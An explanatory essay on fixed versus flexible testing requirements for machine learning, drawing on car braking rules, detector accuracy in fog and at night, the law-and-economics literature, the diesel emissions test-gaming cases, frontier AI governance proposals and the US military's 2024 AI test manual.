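# Fixed or flexible testing requirements for machine learning before its use is known

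## What a testing standard fixes, and why the place of use matters

Machine learning is a way of building software that learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules that engineers write by hand. Nobody can tell from the code how well such a program will do its job, so developers and buyers have to measure it. Test and evaluation means measuring how a system performs and judging from the results whether it is fit for a purpose. A testing standard is any document, binding or voluntary, that sets out what testers must test, how they must test it, or what result a system must reach.

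Governments, armed forces and regulators write standards for machine learning while the technology changes from year to year, often without knowing where a system will run or how serious a mistake there would be. They can write a detailed test now and risk testing for the wrong thing, or write a looser requirement and leave the detail to whoever deploys the system later, and most standards do some of each.

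### The parts of a standard

A US rule for cars shows how the parts fit together. It covers automatic emergency braking systems, which detect an imminent collision and apply the brakes without waiting for the driver. Many of these systems use a camera and a detector, a learned model that marks vehicles and pedestrians in each image. The rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations), does not prescribe a type of sensor or software. As of August 2026, it requires most new light vehicles to comply from September 2029.

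A test of this sort has four elements: the property being tested, the metric that testers record, the procedure (the conditions, equipment and steps), and the pass mark, which is the score or limit that separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones. Standard No. 127 fixes all four for two properties, avoiding pedestrians and avoiding unnecessary braking. These conflict, because a car that brakes far too often will hit very few pedestrians.

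| Element | Stopping for a pedestrian | Not braking without cause |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The car avoids a person in its path | The car does not brake hard for a harmless object |
| Metric | Contact with a test mannequin, yes or no | Peak deceleration beyond what the driver's own braking would produce |
| Procedure | Runs at a mannequin on a dry test track in clear air | Runs at a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, on the same track |
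| Pass mark | No contact | Less than 0.25 g of extra deceleration |

A drafter can fix some of these and leave the rest open. A rule might require that cars avoid pedestrians but let each maker devise the test. Or it might define a common metric without a pass mark, so buyers can compare products and decide for themselves what score is acceptable.

The test procedure determines much of what a standard demands in practice. Under Standard No. 127, testers work at temperatures between 0 and 40 °C, in daylight of at least 2,000 lux or in darkness of at most 0.2 lux. They do not test during rain or snow, or when fog or smoke affects visibility. The standard requires working brakes under those same conditions, so a car whose detector fails in fog can still comply. The standard does require the system to warn the driver when it detects a malfunction, including a loss of performance from an obstructed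 sensor, but that clause does not mention fog.

Two further choices are who sets each element and when to revise it. For emergency braking, a federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, sets all four. Elsewhere, a regulator may name the property, an industry body the procedure and a buyer the pass mark. In November 2026, Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the agency had proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users. The proposal also clarifies parts of the test, but the dispute was about the date. Even after fixing every element, a regulator can loosen a standard considerably by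 changing when it takes effect.

### Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based requirements

Standards also differ in how much freedom they leave the developer. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. Management-based rules govern how the firm plans, technology-based rules govern what it does, and performance-based rules govern the results. Technology-based rules are more often called prescriptive, the term used in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

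A prescriptive requirement specifies the exact procedure, metric or design. Standard No. 127 contains several. For example, the visual warning must be a steady red symbol, and the warning sound must have a fundamental frequency of at least 800 Hz. A performance-based requirement specifies the result and lets the maker choose how to achieve it. For example, the car must not touch the mannequin, but the maker may use a camera, radar or both.

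Under a management-based requirement, the developer must plan, test, document and review, but decides what goes in the plan. For the braking camera, the carmaker would have to list the conditions in which the detector might miss a pedestrian, choose a test and a limit for each, and keep records for an inspector. US food-safety rules already work this way. Coglianese and Lazer describe how a meat processor must identify the points in production where it can control contamination, set its own limit for each point, monitor it and correct any breach. Inspectors may read the plan and take samples, but the firm doesn't need approval in advance. The two scholars find that the approach can work well where firms differ greatly and regulators have trouble measuring the outcome. It is weakest where people disagree about what counts as good management.

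A principle is looser than all of these. It sets a general aim, such as "safe and secure", that the developer must interpret. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* classes principles as performance-based regulation, but separating them is useful in practice because a tester can check for contact with a mannequin but can't check "safe" until somebody has decided what to measure. In a later presentation on regulatory design, Coglianese also puts general duties in a separate category. His grid separates rules about means from rules about ends, and rules aimed at one narrow cause of a problem from rules aimed at the whole problem. Performance-based rules and general duties both set ends, but those set by general duties are wider.

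There is no sharp line between prescriptive and performance-based rules. A US court remarked in *Wood v. General Motors* (1988), in a passage that the Mercatus Center quotes, that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark differs little from requiring the car to have lights. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), a report on a workshop of US regulators and researchers, treats the two kinds of rule as ends of a spectrum. It also shows how much performance-based rules can vary in tightness. A loose rule might require a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, while a tighter one might require it to keep them three feet from the rails.

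One observation from that workshop, which applies directly to machine learning, is that a rule with a broad goal, such as a level of safety for a nuclear plant, can become rigid in the way a prescriptive rule is if it requires a particular modelling method to show compliance. Developers of machine learning models respond strongly to the test they expect. If the main criterion is accuracy on a known set of examples, a model that has memorised those examples can score higher than one that handles real-world cases well.

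### Why a test score describes a data set

That warning about memorised examples comes from Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, a report that MIT Lincoln Laboratory wrote for the US Department of Defense. They start from the point that everyone wants to know a model's error rate on all the data it will receive after release, but nobody can compute it beforehand. Testers estimate it from a sample, and the estimate is good only if the sample contains the conditions that matter in roughly the right proportions.

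The right proportions depend on the deployment context, meaning the task, users, data, surroundings and consequences of error where people actually use the system. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use.

An illustrative calculation, with invented figures, shows what a change in proportions alone can do. Suppose a detector finds 98% of objects in clear weather and 70% in fog. If a share *f* of all objects appears in fog, the overall detection rate in per cent is

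98 × (1 − *f*) + 70 × *f* = 98 − 28*f*.

A detector that scores 98% in clear conditions and 70% in fog will score 95.2% on a test set that is 90% clear and 10% foggy. In a place where 60% of cases are foggy, the same detector will score 81.2%. If the pass mark is 90%, the detector passes the test but would fail by the same standard where it is used. Its score falls below 90% wherever more than about 29% of cases are foggy.

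Collecting more images of the same kind would not help. With 10,000 independent objects in the test set, the standard error of the 95.2% figure is already only about 0.2 percentage points, while the difference between that figure and the one for the foggy place is 14 points. Brown and colleagues make the general point that a larger sample reduces random fluctuation, but only a more representative one reduces bias.

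Separate results for each condition help more. If the testers publish both 98% and 70%, a buyer in the foggy place can weight them by the local share of fog and get 81.2% before buying. Brown and colleagues recommend measuring performance on subsets for this reason, and they want evaluators to tell operators which conditions the tests covered. There will still be no figure for sandstorms if the test set has no images of them, and the buyer's estimate depends on the fog in the test images resembling the local fog.

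Measurements on real detectors show the same pattern. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) adjusted only the confidence threshold of an existing detector, the score above which it treats a marked box as a real object, aiming to miss no more than 20% of objects. On about 1,000 traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 25.1% of the objects in fog when it used a single threshold for all weather. On a larger set of driving images, it missed 28% to 36% of objects at night when it used a threshold tuned on clear days.

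Separate thresholds for each condition brought the misses back within the limit, but at night the detector then raised between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. A standard that limited only the miss rate would pass that detector. The false-braking test in Standard No. 127 guards against this sort of result.

It is hard to guess which conditions will hurt a detector's performance. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Their measure combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. It fell by 3% or less in fog and by 50% to 63% at night. Here too, the averages hid differences between types of object. At night the score for cars dropped by 22% to 34%, and the score for buses by more than 75%. Someone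 who relied on intuition and tested only fog would have missed the much larger drop at night. Under Standard No. 127, testers run the trials against other vehicles in daylight.

These figures need some caution because the clear and adverse images came from different collections, so weather was not the only difference, and the night set contained only 22 trucks. The two studies also disagree about fog, though they used different photographs, and Taylor and colleagues looked at misses at one chosen threshold, while Mahin and colleagues used a score that covers many thresholds.

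*WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets for studying distribution shift, measures the harm of a shift as the gap between a model's performance on data like its training data and its performance on data from elsewhere. It calls the choice of comparison "crucial but subtle". For the night-time result, a comparison with detectors trained on night images would show how much of the fall comes from unfamiliarity and how much from darkness being hard for any camera. *WILDS* also leaves out several data sets in which a real shift caused no large drop, so a shift is a reason to measure performance again, though the result may be fine.

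The problem extends beyond cameras. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance, in some cases because the test environment differs materially from real-world conditions.

### Component tests and operational tests

Weather is only one part of a deployment context, and a score on stored images leaves out the driver, the brakes and other traffic. Running a detector on stored images is a component test, which examines one part of the system during development. Operational testing examines the whole system with its real users in realistic conditions.

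Armed forces build their test programmes around this difference. The National Academies, advising the US Air Force, describe developmental testing as verifying that components, subsystems and their integration meet technical specifications, and operational testing as dealing with tactics and operating concepts. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, add that results from contractors, developmental testers and operational testers are hard to combine because these groups belong to different organisations, have different aims and work at different levels of realism. Conventional equipment can move through the phases in order, but a fault that appears in a learned system in the field may send the team back to the model and its data.

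The braking test falls somewhere in between. It uses a complete car, so it goes well beyond a component test, but the driver follows a script, the sensors are clean and the pedestrian is a mannequin. It cannot show whether drivers have learned to ignore the warning, or whether road grime blocks the camera's view by February.

More testing closes only part of this gap. A 2025 Pentagon guidebook states that "comprehensive testing is no longer feasible" for many AI components and systems (quoted in slides from CSIAC, a defence information centre, 2025). Somebody has to choose which conditions to test, and the choice is easier for a person who knows how the system will be used.

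### What a standard can still fix in advance

"We do not know how it will be used" can describe three different situations, and they leave different elements of a standard open.

In one case, nobody has decided how the detector will be used. For example, a firm may plan to sell it to carmakers, port operators and drone builders it has yet to meet. A standard can still fix the general property to test (finding objects in images) and common metrics, such as misses and false alarms in each condition. It can also fix much of the procedure, including how many examples each condition needs, who may see the test images beforehand, and which conditions the seller must disclose. It can't set a defensible pass mark until the use is known, because the right mark depends on the consequences of errors.

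Taylor and colleagues express that dependence in a simple formula. Let λ be the number of false alarms that a user would accept to avoid one miss, and let *p* be the probability that a marked box is a real object. Measured in false alarms, the expected loss is λ*p* from discarding the box and 1 − *p* from keeping it, so the user should keep it if *p* is at least 1/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for a user who weighs the two errors equally, and 5% for one who would accept nineteen false alarms to avoid one miss. The drafter of a standard can't choose λ without knowing the use, and for a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks, even the property to test is in doubt.

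Emergency braking is a second situation, where the use is clear but the conditions vary. The aim is to avoid pedestrians in every town, so a standard can fix the property, metric and pass mark from the start. The list of test conditions and the weight of each remain open. Standard No. 127 covers some of this variation by setting ranges instead of single values. When the car ahead is stationary and the driver does not intervene, testers may choose any speed from 10 to 80 km/h, so a manufacturer has little reason to tune the system to one speed.

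Drafters can also apply the pass mark to each condition separately. The detector in the fog example would then fail because of its 70% score, whatever the mix of conditions. Brown and colleagues suggest that evaluators might accept a lower score on data far from what the designers assumed. That is reasonable for learning how gracefully a model degrades, but harder to defend as a condition of approval, since pedestrians are no safer in unusual weather. Drafters who allow a lower score should probably also limit where the system may operate.

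The remaining situation is a change to the model itself, through new training data or a software update. The property, metric, pass mark and written procedure carry over from one version to the next, but the result does not, because it applies only to the version tested. Seif and colleagues note that a model's behaviour shifts as its training data change, so the standard needs to specify what triggers a retest. Brown and colleagues no longer count test images as unseen once a developer has received them, and they advise using a new set for the next round. If a standard specifies one set of images to make everyone's results comparable, the comparison becomes less useful with each version that developers tune to those images.

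## The arguments for fixing requirements early and for leaving them open

A drafter who can fix a test in advance still has to decide whether to do it. Waiting also has a drawback, because somebody must then work out what counts as an adequate test for each system. Economists of law have a simple way of comparing the drawbacks of the two choices.

### What a rule costs and when it pays

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice largely as one of timing. Lawmakers can decide what a law requires before people act, which Kaplow calls a rule, or leave a court or regulator to decide afterwards, which Kaplow calls a standard. "Principle" is a safer word for the second here, because a testing standard can be either.

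A rule usually takes more effort to write, because the drafter must find out beforehand what good conduct would be. A principle takes more effort to use, because everyone who has to obey it, and whoever judges them later, must work out what it requires. Which of the two takes less effort overall therefore depends heavily on how often people will have to apply it.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply to each system, while a principle costs 20 to write and 5 to apply. For *n* systems the totals are

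rule: 100 + *n*

principle: 20 + 5*n*

They meet at 20 systems, where both come to 120. With fewer systems the principle is cheaper, and with more the rule is.

If the technology changes and the rule becomes obsolete after 10 systems, the rule will have cost 110 by then, against 70 for the principle. If each replacement costs another 100 and also lasts for ten systems, the rule will always be more expensive, because each further batch of ten costs 110 under the rule and 50 under the principle. The rule saves 4 per system, so in the long run each version would have to last for more than 25 systems to recover its 100.

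The result changes if an amendment costs 30 instead of 100. Each later batch then costs 40 under the rule and 50 under the principle, and the total costs are equal after 50 systems. So a regulator who can amend a technical annex in a few months has more reason to write detailed rules than one who must go back to parliament each time.

These calculations leave out harm. If the rule lets through faults that cost 2 per system more than under the principle, its saving per system falls from 4 to 2 and the break-even point rises to 40 systems. If the extra cost is 4 or more, the rule never breaks even. But principles let faults through too. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule, if they can easily find out what it means for them, than a command whose content is settled only after they have acted. A developer who guesses wrongly what "adequate testing" means will test too little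 or spend money on the wrong tests.

Kaplow also separates when a requirement is written from how detailed it is. A common complaint about rules is that they catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones, but much of that trouble comes from the requirement being too simple, regardless of when it was written. For example, a pass mark of 90% for a pedestrian detector in all weather is crude. The drafter can add a separate limit for fog before any accident happens, though each refinement takes more work to write.

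### What a fixed test gives buyers, inspectors and developers

The most practical argument for fixing a test early is that it makes results comparable. Without a common metric and procedure, two makers of detectors may each choose their own test photographs, and a buyer who sees scores of 95% and 92% can't tell whether the difference comes from the detectors or the photographs.

An official ranking holds only for the conditions in the test. The detector from the earlier example finds 98% of objects in clear weather and 70% in fog, while a rival finds 95% and 90%. On a test set with 10% fog, the first detector finds more objects overall, 95.2% to 94.5%. In a place where 60% of cases are foggy, the rival finds more, 92% to 81.2%, so a buyer there who relied on the official ranking would choose the wrong product. Publishing a result for each condition would solve this problem, but it also requires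 a common procedure, so the example is an argument against a single overall score more than against fixing the test.

Fixed tests also take little work to enforce. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a speed limit with an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed. An officer can enforce the limit with a speed camera, but to enforce the instruction, somebody has to judge the road, the traffic and the weather in every case. This difference will matter more to an agency with two machine learning specialists and several hundred products to check than to one with its own laboratory.

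Fixing requirements early gives developers certainty. They know what will satisfy the regulator before they spend money, which can encourage long-term investment. Schuett and colleagues accept this but note that checking a product against a long list of technical rules can be expensive, while some principles are easy to follow. They also think that the largest AI developers, with their millions of customers, can tolerate some uncertainty. That second point hardly applies to a small supplier of braking cameras, which may need to know what the test is before a bank will lend it money.

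Finally, a fixed test stops developers from deciding how their own systems are tested. A firm that chooses the property, metric, procedure and pass mark can choose ones that its system already satisfies. It may do this without dishonesty, because its engineers will have run many tests during development and it is natural to report the ones that went well.

Defenders of openness answer that someone must strictly examine the developer's choices. Schuett and colleagues agree that market pressure pushes firms to underinvest in safety, and they want regulators and independent third parties to watch closely how firms interpret an open requirement. The answer is fair, but it adds a large expense to regulating by principles, because this oversight requires expert staff with access to the firm's systems. If a government adopts the principle without hiring the staff, the objection still holds.

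### Engines that passed the test and polluted on the road

An engine can pass a fixed emissions test and still pollute more on the road, as regulators of diesel engines learned. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required makers of heavy truck engines to meet an emissions limit in the laboratory. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) describes how the test averaged emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The makers built engines that passed, but after a period on the open road, the onboard computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make the engine more responsive, and emissions rose.

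Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone. They cite an estimate that this was like adding 65 million cars a year to the roads, and write that the pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. In October 1998 seven manufacturers settled with the government. The penalties came to $83.4 million, and the firms agreed to spend more than a billion dollars, according to the EPA's *Mack Trucks Diesel Engine Settlement*.

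Not everyone saw this as simple cheating, because the engines had met the limit on the agency's own test. In *Regulating by Litigation*, Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak treat the lawsuit as a form of regulation. A badly designed test also leads to disputes like this one, since a firm that has passed can say that it did what the law required. Volkswagen later programmed its diesel cars in much the same way. They emitted more than 40 times the permitted level on the road, but the company escaped discovery for nearly seven years.

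Performance-based rules let each firm find the cheapest way to meet the goal. Coglianese and Nash (2017), in *The Law of the Test*, point out that this freedom also helps firms find ways to pass the test while defeating the policy behind it. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, distinguishes outright evasion from "teaching to the test", in which a firm satisfies the letter of the requirement at the expense of its purpose.

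Machine learning makes it easy to evade a test or teach to it. A developer could evade the test by training a detector on the official test images, or teach to it by tuning the detector for clear weather because testers never go out in fog. Even a developer who intends neither may get a misleadingly high score by training fifty versions of a model and releasing whichever scores highest.

In the diesel case, the EPA kept its limits and made the test procedure harder to predict, so the case does not show that regulators should leave tests open. *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution from 2004 and Later Model Year* (Federal Register, 2000) added test procedures, starting with the 2007 model year, that covered a broad range of operating conditions. The EPA's *Final Rule on In-Use Testing Program for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines and Vehicles* describes a further programme that had manufacturers test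 customers' trucks that were already in use.

Those changes have close equivalents for machine learning. A regulator can publish the range of conditions but keep the actual test images secret, draw new images for each round, and sample the system's results after release. Coglianese and Nash similarly want regulators to anticipate how firms might respond to a test and then keep looking for signs of evasion. All of this costs money, so a fixed test that resists gaming is more expensive to enforce than the cheap-enforcement argument suggests.

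### Rules that age and rules that come too early

Critics of early rules have three main complaints. The first is that rules go out of date. How much this matters depends mostly on how many systems a rule covers between revisions and how much a revision costs, as the break-even figures show. The parts of a test also age at different speeds. "Share of pedestrians missed" is likely to be a sensible metric for decades, while a set of street photographs may be out of date within a few years, so a drafter can put the metric in the regulation and the photographs in an annex.

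Another complaint is that detailed rules encourage box-ticking, in which staff complete the listed steps and stop thinking about what might go wrong. A principle at least obliges them to consider what "safe" means for their product. But a firm can also treat an open requirement as a formality, by writing a risk assessment that nobody reads. In New Zealand, according to The Regulatory Review, open, performance-based building rules contributed to a serious national problem with leaking buildings. Schuett and colleagues are unsure whether the box-ticking argument favours rules or principles. A firm with bad incentives may game a rule, but it may also interpret a principle to suit itself.

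It seems harder to answer the complaint that rules bind people before anyone knows what good practice is. Suppose a hurried drafter had written a test for detectors that covered fog but left out darkness, which did far more damage than fog in measurements by Mahin and colleagues. Every maker would have spent its budget on handling fog. A later amendment could correct the text, but the money would already be spent, and the firms that had spent it would have a reason to resist the change.

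US nuclear regulation is an example of early rules that disappointed. According to Schuett and colleagues, regulators began with specific requirements for power plants, which operators found very burdensome and which did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with AI is weakened by the US military having developed nuclear technology first, so regulators initially knew more than the industry did. In AI the companies know more, which makes an early mistake by the regulator even more likely.

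A legislature can limit the damage from fixing requirements early by giving a rule an expiry date. A regulator can also require firms to report results on a common metric for some years before it sets a pass mark, so that the evidence for the mark comes from real products. Tests can also become entrenched when requirements are left open, because firms build tools and habits around whichever tests they choose first.

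### A proposal to start with principles and harden them

Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, bring these arguments together in a proposal for frontier AI, their term for the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that how specific a requirement should be, from abstract principle to specific rule, depends on the requirement and can change over time. They therefore reject choosing one approach for a whole body of law.

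To find the most specific wording that a requirement can bear, they ask four questions:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear which behaviour would reduce it?
- How much does legal certainty matter?
- How closely do the firms' incentives match the aim of the regulation?

They then ask whether the legislature, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary standards should supply the detail. The answer depends on who has the expertise and information, how often the text will need updating and how hard that is, and whether the chosen body's interests match the public's. It also depends on whether a higher authority can supervise the work and take it back if necessary.

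They apply these questions to nine safety practices from a list the UK government published in 2023, with varying results. Rules on what developers must report can already be quite specific, because governments know what they want to ask and firms have commercial reasons to withhold information. Requirements for protecting models from theft can be moderately specific, because national security agencies know a great deal about theft but the defences that AI systems need are still developing.

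Schuett and colleagues favour abstract requirements for model evaluations, the tests that look for dangerous abilities, in legislation, regulation and even voluntary standards. In 2024 they described the field as "more art than science". Their main technical reason is that results depend on elicitation, the use of careful prompts, added tools or further training to draw out what a model can do. A model may fail a task under one method and succeed under another, and the best method differs from model to model. If a rule fixed one method for everyone, testers would measure some models far less thoroughly than others.

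The loosest wording they consider would require companies to use adequate methods for testing their systems. A somewhat tighter wording would specify evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), list the types of ability to look for, and require companies to involve independent testers and take the results into account when deciding whether to release a system. Of the four elements, the tighter wording fixes the property and leaves the metric, the procedure and the pass mark open.

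One difficulty with the elicitation argument is that the people best able to reveal a model's dangerous abilities work for the company that wants to sell it. Schuett and colleagues therefore combine their principles with considerable supervision. Regulators would need information from the companies and the power to correct bad practice, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices. Before release, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Governments would urgently need to build their own expertise.

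As good practice emerges and regulators gain that expertise, the requirements should become more like rules. This is sensible, but a company that prefers looser requirements can always argue for delay by saying that practice has not settled. A legislature that followed the advice might want to set a date for reviewing each principle.

Schuett and colleagues list the seven assumptions that the proposal depends on. The right-hand column of the table gives what would follow if each were false.

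| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly | Drafters can aim specific rules at known risks |
| Many safety practices are still immature | Drafters can require the practices that work |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Rules sacrifice less innovation, because others can supply it |
| Developers' incentives do not match the public interest | Firms need less supervision, and the case for rules weakens |
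| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Regulators can write good detailed rules themselves |
| Regulators can judge a firm's practices more easily than they can write rules | Supervision of open principles stops working |
| Frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | Firms need the certainty that rules give |

Schuett and colleagues write that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if one or more of the assumptions is open to challenge. They describe three conditions that would together favour it: adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can turn them into requirements, people outside the leading companies can innovate about as well as those inside, and legal certainty is a key aim. In 2024 they did not think, on balance, that all three conditions were met.

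The assumption about incentives is an exception to that general statement. If developers wanted exactly what the public wants, their reading of a principle would be trustworthy, and by the paper's own four questions the requirement could be looser. If any of the other six assumptions is false, that does support using rules, though some support it more than others. The strongest support probably comes if officials can't judge a firm's practices more easily than they can prescribe them. If officials can't tell a good safety case from a poor one, a principle leaves developers to judge their own compliance, and a crude fixed test might be less bad.

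The advice was also not meant for all machine learning. With emergency braking, people understand the risk, the remedy works and many manufacturers sell to a mass market, so several of the assumptions fail and a fixed test is reasonable. Kaplow's model supports the same distinction. Schuett and colleagues count only a handful of companies that build frontier models, so a rule's cost would be spread over few uses. The number of uses rises sharply if every firm that builds a product on such a model must also interpret the principle.

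### Why a crash test is both open and fixed

It is easy in this debate to mistake detailed rules for broad principles. Schuett and colleagues give car crash tests as a common case of principle-based regulation, in which manufacturers meet broad safety objectives and do not have to follow specific test procedures, but crash tests are among the most detailed procedures in any field. The US standard for occupant protection, No. 208, sets the speeds at which testers drive a car carrying instrumented dummies into a rigid barrier, and it limits the readings at the head, chest and legs.

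All four elements of that test are fixed: the property (protection of the occupants), the metric (forces and movements in the dummy), the procedure and the pass mark. The design of the car is open, so a manufacturer can use a stiffer frame, a different airbag or a longer bonnet. The crash test is therefore a performance-based requirement with a tightly fixed test, like the pedestrian test for emergency braking.

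"How much freedom should developers have?" is thus two questions, one about the product and one about the test. Several arguments for openness concern only the product. Schuett and colleagues, for example, fear that rules would discourage companies from inventing better safety measures. That is a good reason not to prescribe a particular training method, but it does not justify letting each company choose its own test. The elicitation argument is the better argument for keeping evaluation requirements open, because it casts doubt on whether one test procedure can measure different models equally well.

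The same confusion affects their example of a rule, that developers must evaluate a frontier system for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A company could satisfy this rule with a weak test and no pass mark, even though it sounds strict compared with "safe and secure".

### Who should supply the missing detail

Under management-based regulation, the firm fills in any elements of a test that the law leaves open. It must write a plan, follow it and keep records. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) found that almost every government approach to AI at the time, mandatory or voluntary, was management-based.

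Machine learning meets only some of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for management-based regulation to succeed. Firms differ greatly and regulators have trouble measuring the outcome, which favours the approach. But people disagree about what good management is, at least for the newest models, which counts against it. An inspector can tell whether a meat processor has kept its chiller below the temperature limit in its plan, but it is much less clear how an inspector should judge a plan to "monitor for emerging risks".

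Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, would give the work to a new kind of business, the private regulator. A government would set the required outcome, which could be a number, such as how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete for customers.

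Elected governments would set the aim and, if they chose a number, the pass mark. Private regulators would compete over the procedure. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition would bring investment into testing tools that they think governments are unlikely to build, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions. A private regulator could also work in many countries and adjust its service to each country's goals.

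Companies might pick the most lenient regulator on offer. Hadfield and Clark want governments to set rules that protect the integrity of the market, and a government could withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients did badly, but only if it could tell that they were doing badly. It could probably do this for bank fraud, where losses are frequent and leave records. For rare disasters, it would not have evidence that a regulator was lax until a disaster happened. Hadfield and Clark themselves expect the model to suit some circumstances and not others.

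Private consensus standards are the established way to divide this work. A body such as the International Organization for Standardization brings together specialists from companies, universities and governments, who agree on a technical document that anyone may adopt. The committee members know the technology better than most legislators, and a single test that many countries accept saves manufacturers from repeating tests in each country. Users can also find faults in a voluntary standard before it becomes law. Since 1996, the US National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act has directed federal agencies to use such standards where practical. In the EU, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed body is legally presumed to comply with the law that the standard supports.

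Hadfield and Clark object that this leaves political choices to people whom nobody elected. An engineering committee cannot use its expertise to settle how much risk to health is acceptable in return for innovation. Schuett and colleagues add that industry may dominate the committees and that reaching consensus among many parties can be slow, which weakens the claim that private bodies keep up with technology better than governments do. They suggest that regulators keep the power to decide whether following a standard counts as compliance.

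Dividing responsibility for the four elements between a committee and a public body could answer much of this objection. A committee is well placed to define how testers count misses and false alarms and how they should run a trial. The exchange rate between the two errors, λ in the earlier formula, is the number of unnecessary braking events considered worth one avoided collision. A public body should set it because it is a judgement about other people's safety and convenience. In practice the two roles can overlap, since a committee that chooses easy test conditions makes the test easier to pass even if the numerical pass mark stays the same.

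### Whether a test result can support a rule at all

The arguments so far assume that a good enough test would give a regulator reliable information about a system's later behaviour. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky and co-authors, January 2025) denies this for modern machine learning. After examining technologies that governments have regulated successfully, it concludes that a test provides such information only where a causal theory links its result to later performance. Crash tests meet this condition because physics explains why a car that protects its occupants at one speed should also protect them at lower speeds, so one test gives information about many untested crashes.

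Stanovsky and co-authors argue that deep learning models offer no such link. These models pick up statistical patterns from their training data, and nobody has a theory that justifies extending test results to cases outside the test. They would therefore require human oversight for high-risk uses and, for lower-risk ones, concentrate on telling users about the system's limits.

If they are right, the objection applies to both sides of the debate. Turning a principle into a fixed benchmark would produce a precise number that predicts little. Leaving the choice to developers would not help, because developers have no causal theory either.

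The claim is probably too strong for systems with a narrow and well-known use. Statistics can support a prediction without a theory of causes if the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the system will meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Testers can also test many points across a range instead of reasoning from one. The braking standard uses a range of test speeds because a detector that succeeds at 80 km/h might still fail at 30 km/h.

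Both replies depend on knowing the range. If a detector is moved to a port where salt spray coats the lens, the old sample no longer represents the conditions of use, and no one can tell whether the old score still holds without some understanding of why the detector works. The objection is therefore stronger the more the conditions of use differ from those of the test, and it is strongest for a general-purpose model, which has no definite set of future cases to sample. A regulator can still measure such a system once it is in use, as the EPA came to do with trucks, but some of the evidence will then come after the first users have taken the risk.

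## The US military's 2024 test manual for AI

Armed forces rarely know where they will use a detector, and an enemy will try to make detection harder. A model trained on tanks in summer fields may have to find tanks under snow and camouflage netting. The US Department of Defense still has to tell its programmes how to test such a model, often years before anybody uses it in combat.

Before the Pentagon wrote detailed procedures, Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz argued in *Building Trust through Testing* (2020) that its test system suited hardware and conventional software better than models that learn from data. They wanted the department to decide early who would coordinate testing across the armed services, and to develop common testing standards with industry. A risk-based framework would determine the amount and type of testing. Under such a framework, a model that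 sorts maintenance records would face lighter tests than one that marks targets.

The National Academies' 2023 study for the Air Force found that the service had no mature, standard process for testing AI. The study called for a senior leader in charge of AI testing, and for tests throughout a system's life, because a model can get worse after delivery as conditions change. Both reports recommended that the military first improve how it organises testing, and neither proposed a pass mark.

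### What the manual covers

In December 2024, the Department of Defense issued binding procedures in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual comes from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office independently judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. It applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the department buys through its acquisition system, including secret programmes. It governs operational testing and live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it can do. DOT&E may approve exceptions for the systems it oversees.

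The procedures centre on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples people have labelled with the right answer. The manual calls this the most mature area for testing. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward to make a series of choices, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It also leaves out "other advanced types of AI", which it does not define. The department will update the manual when test procedures for these techniques "mature".

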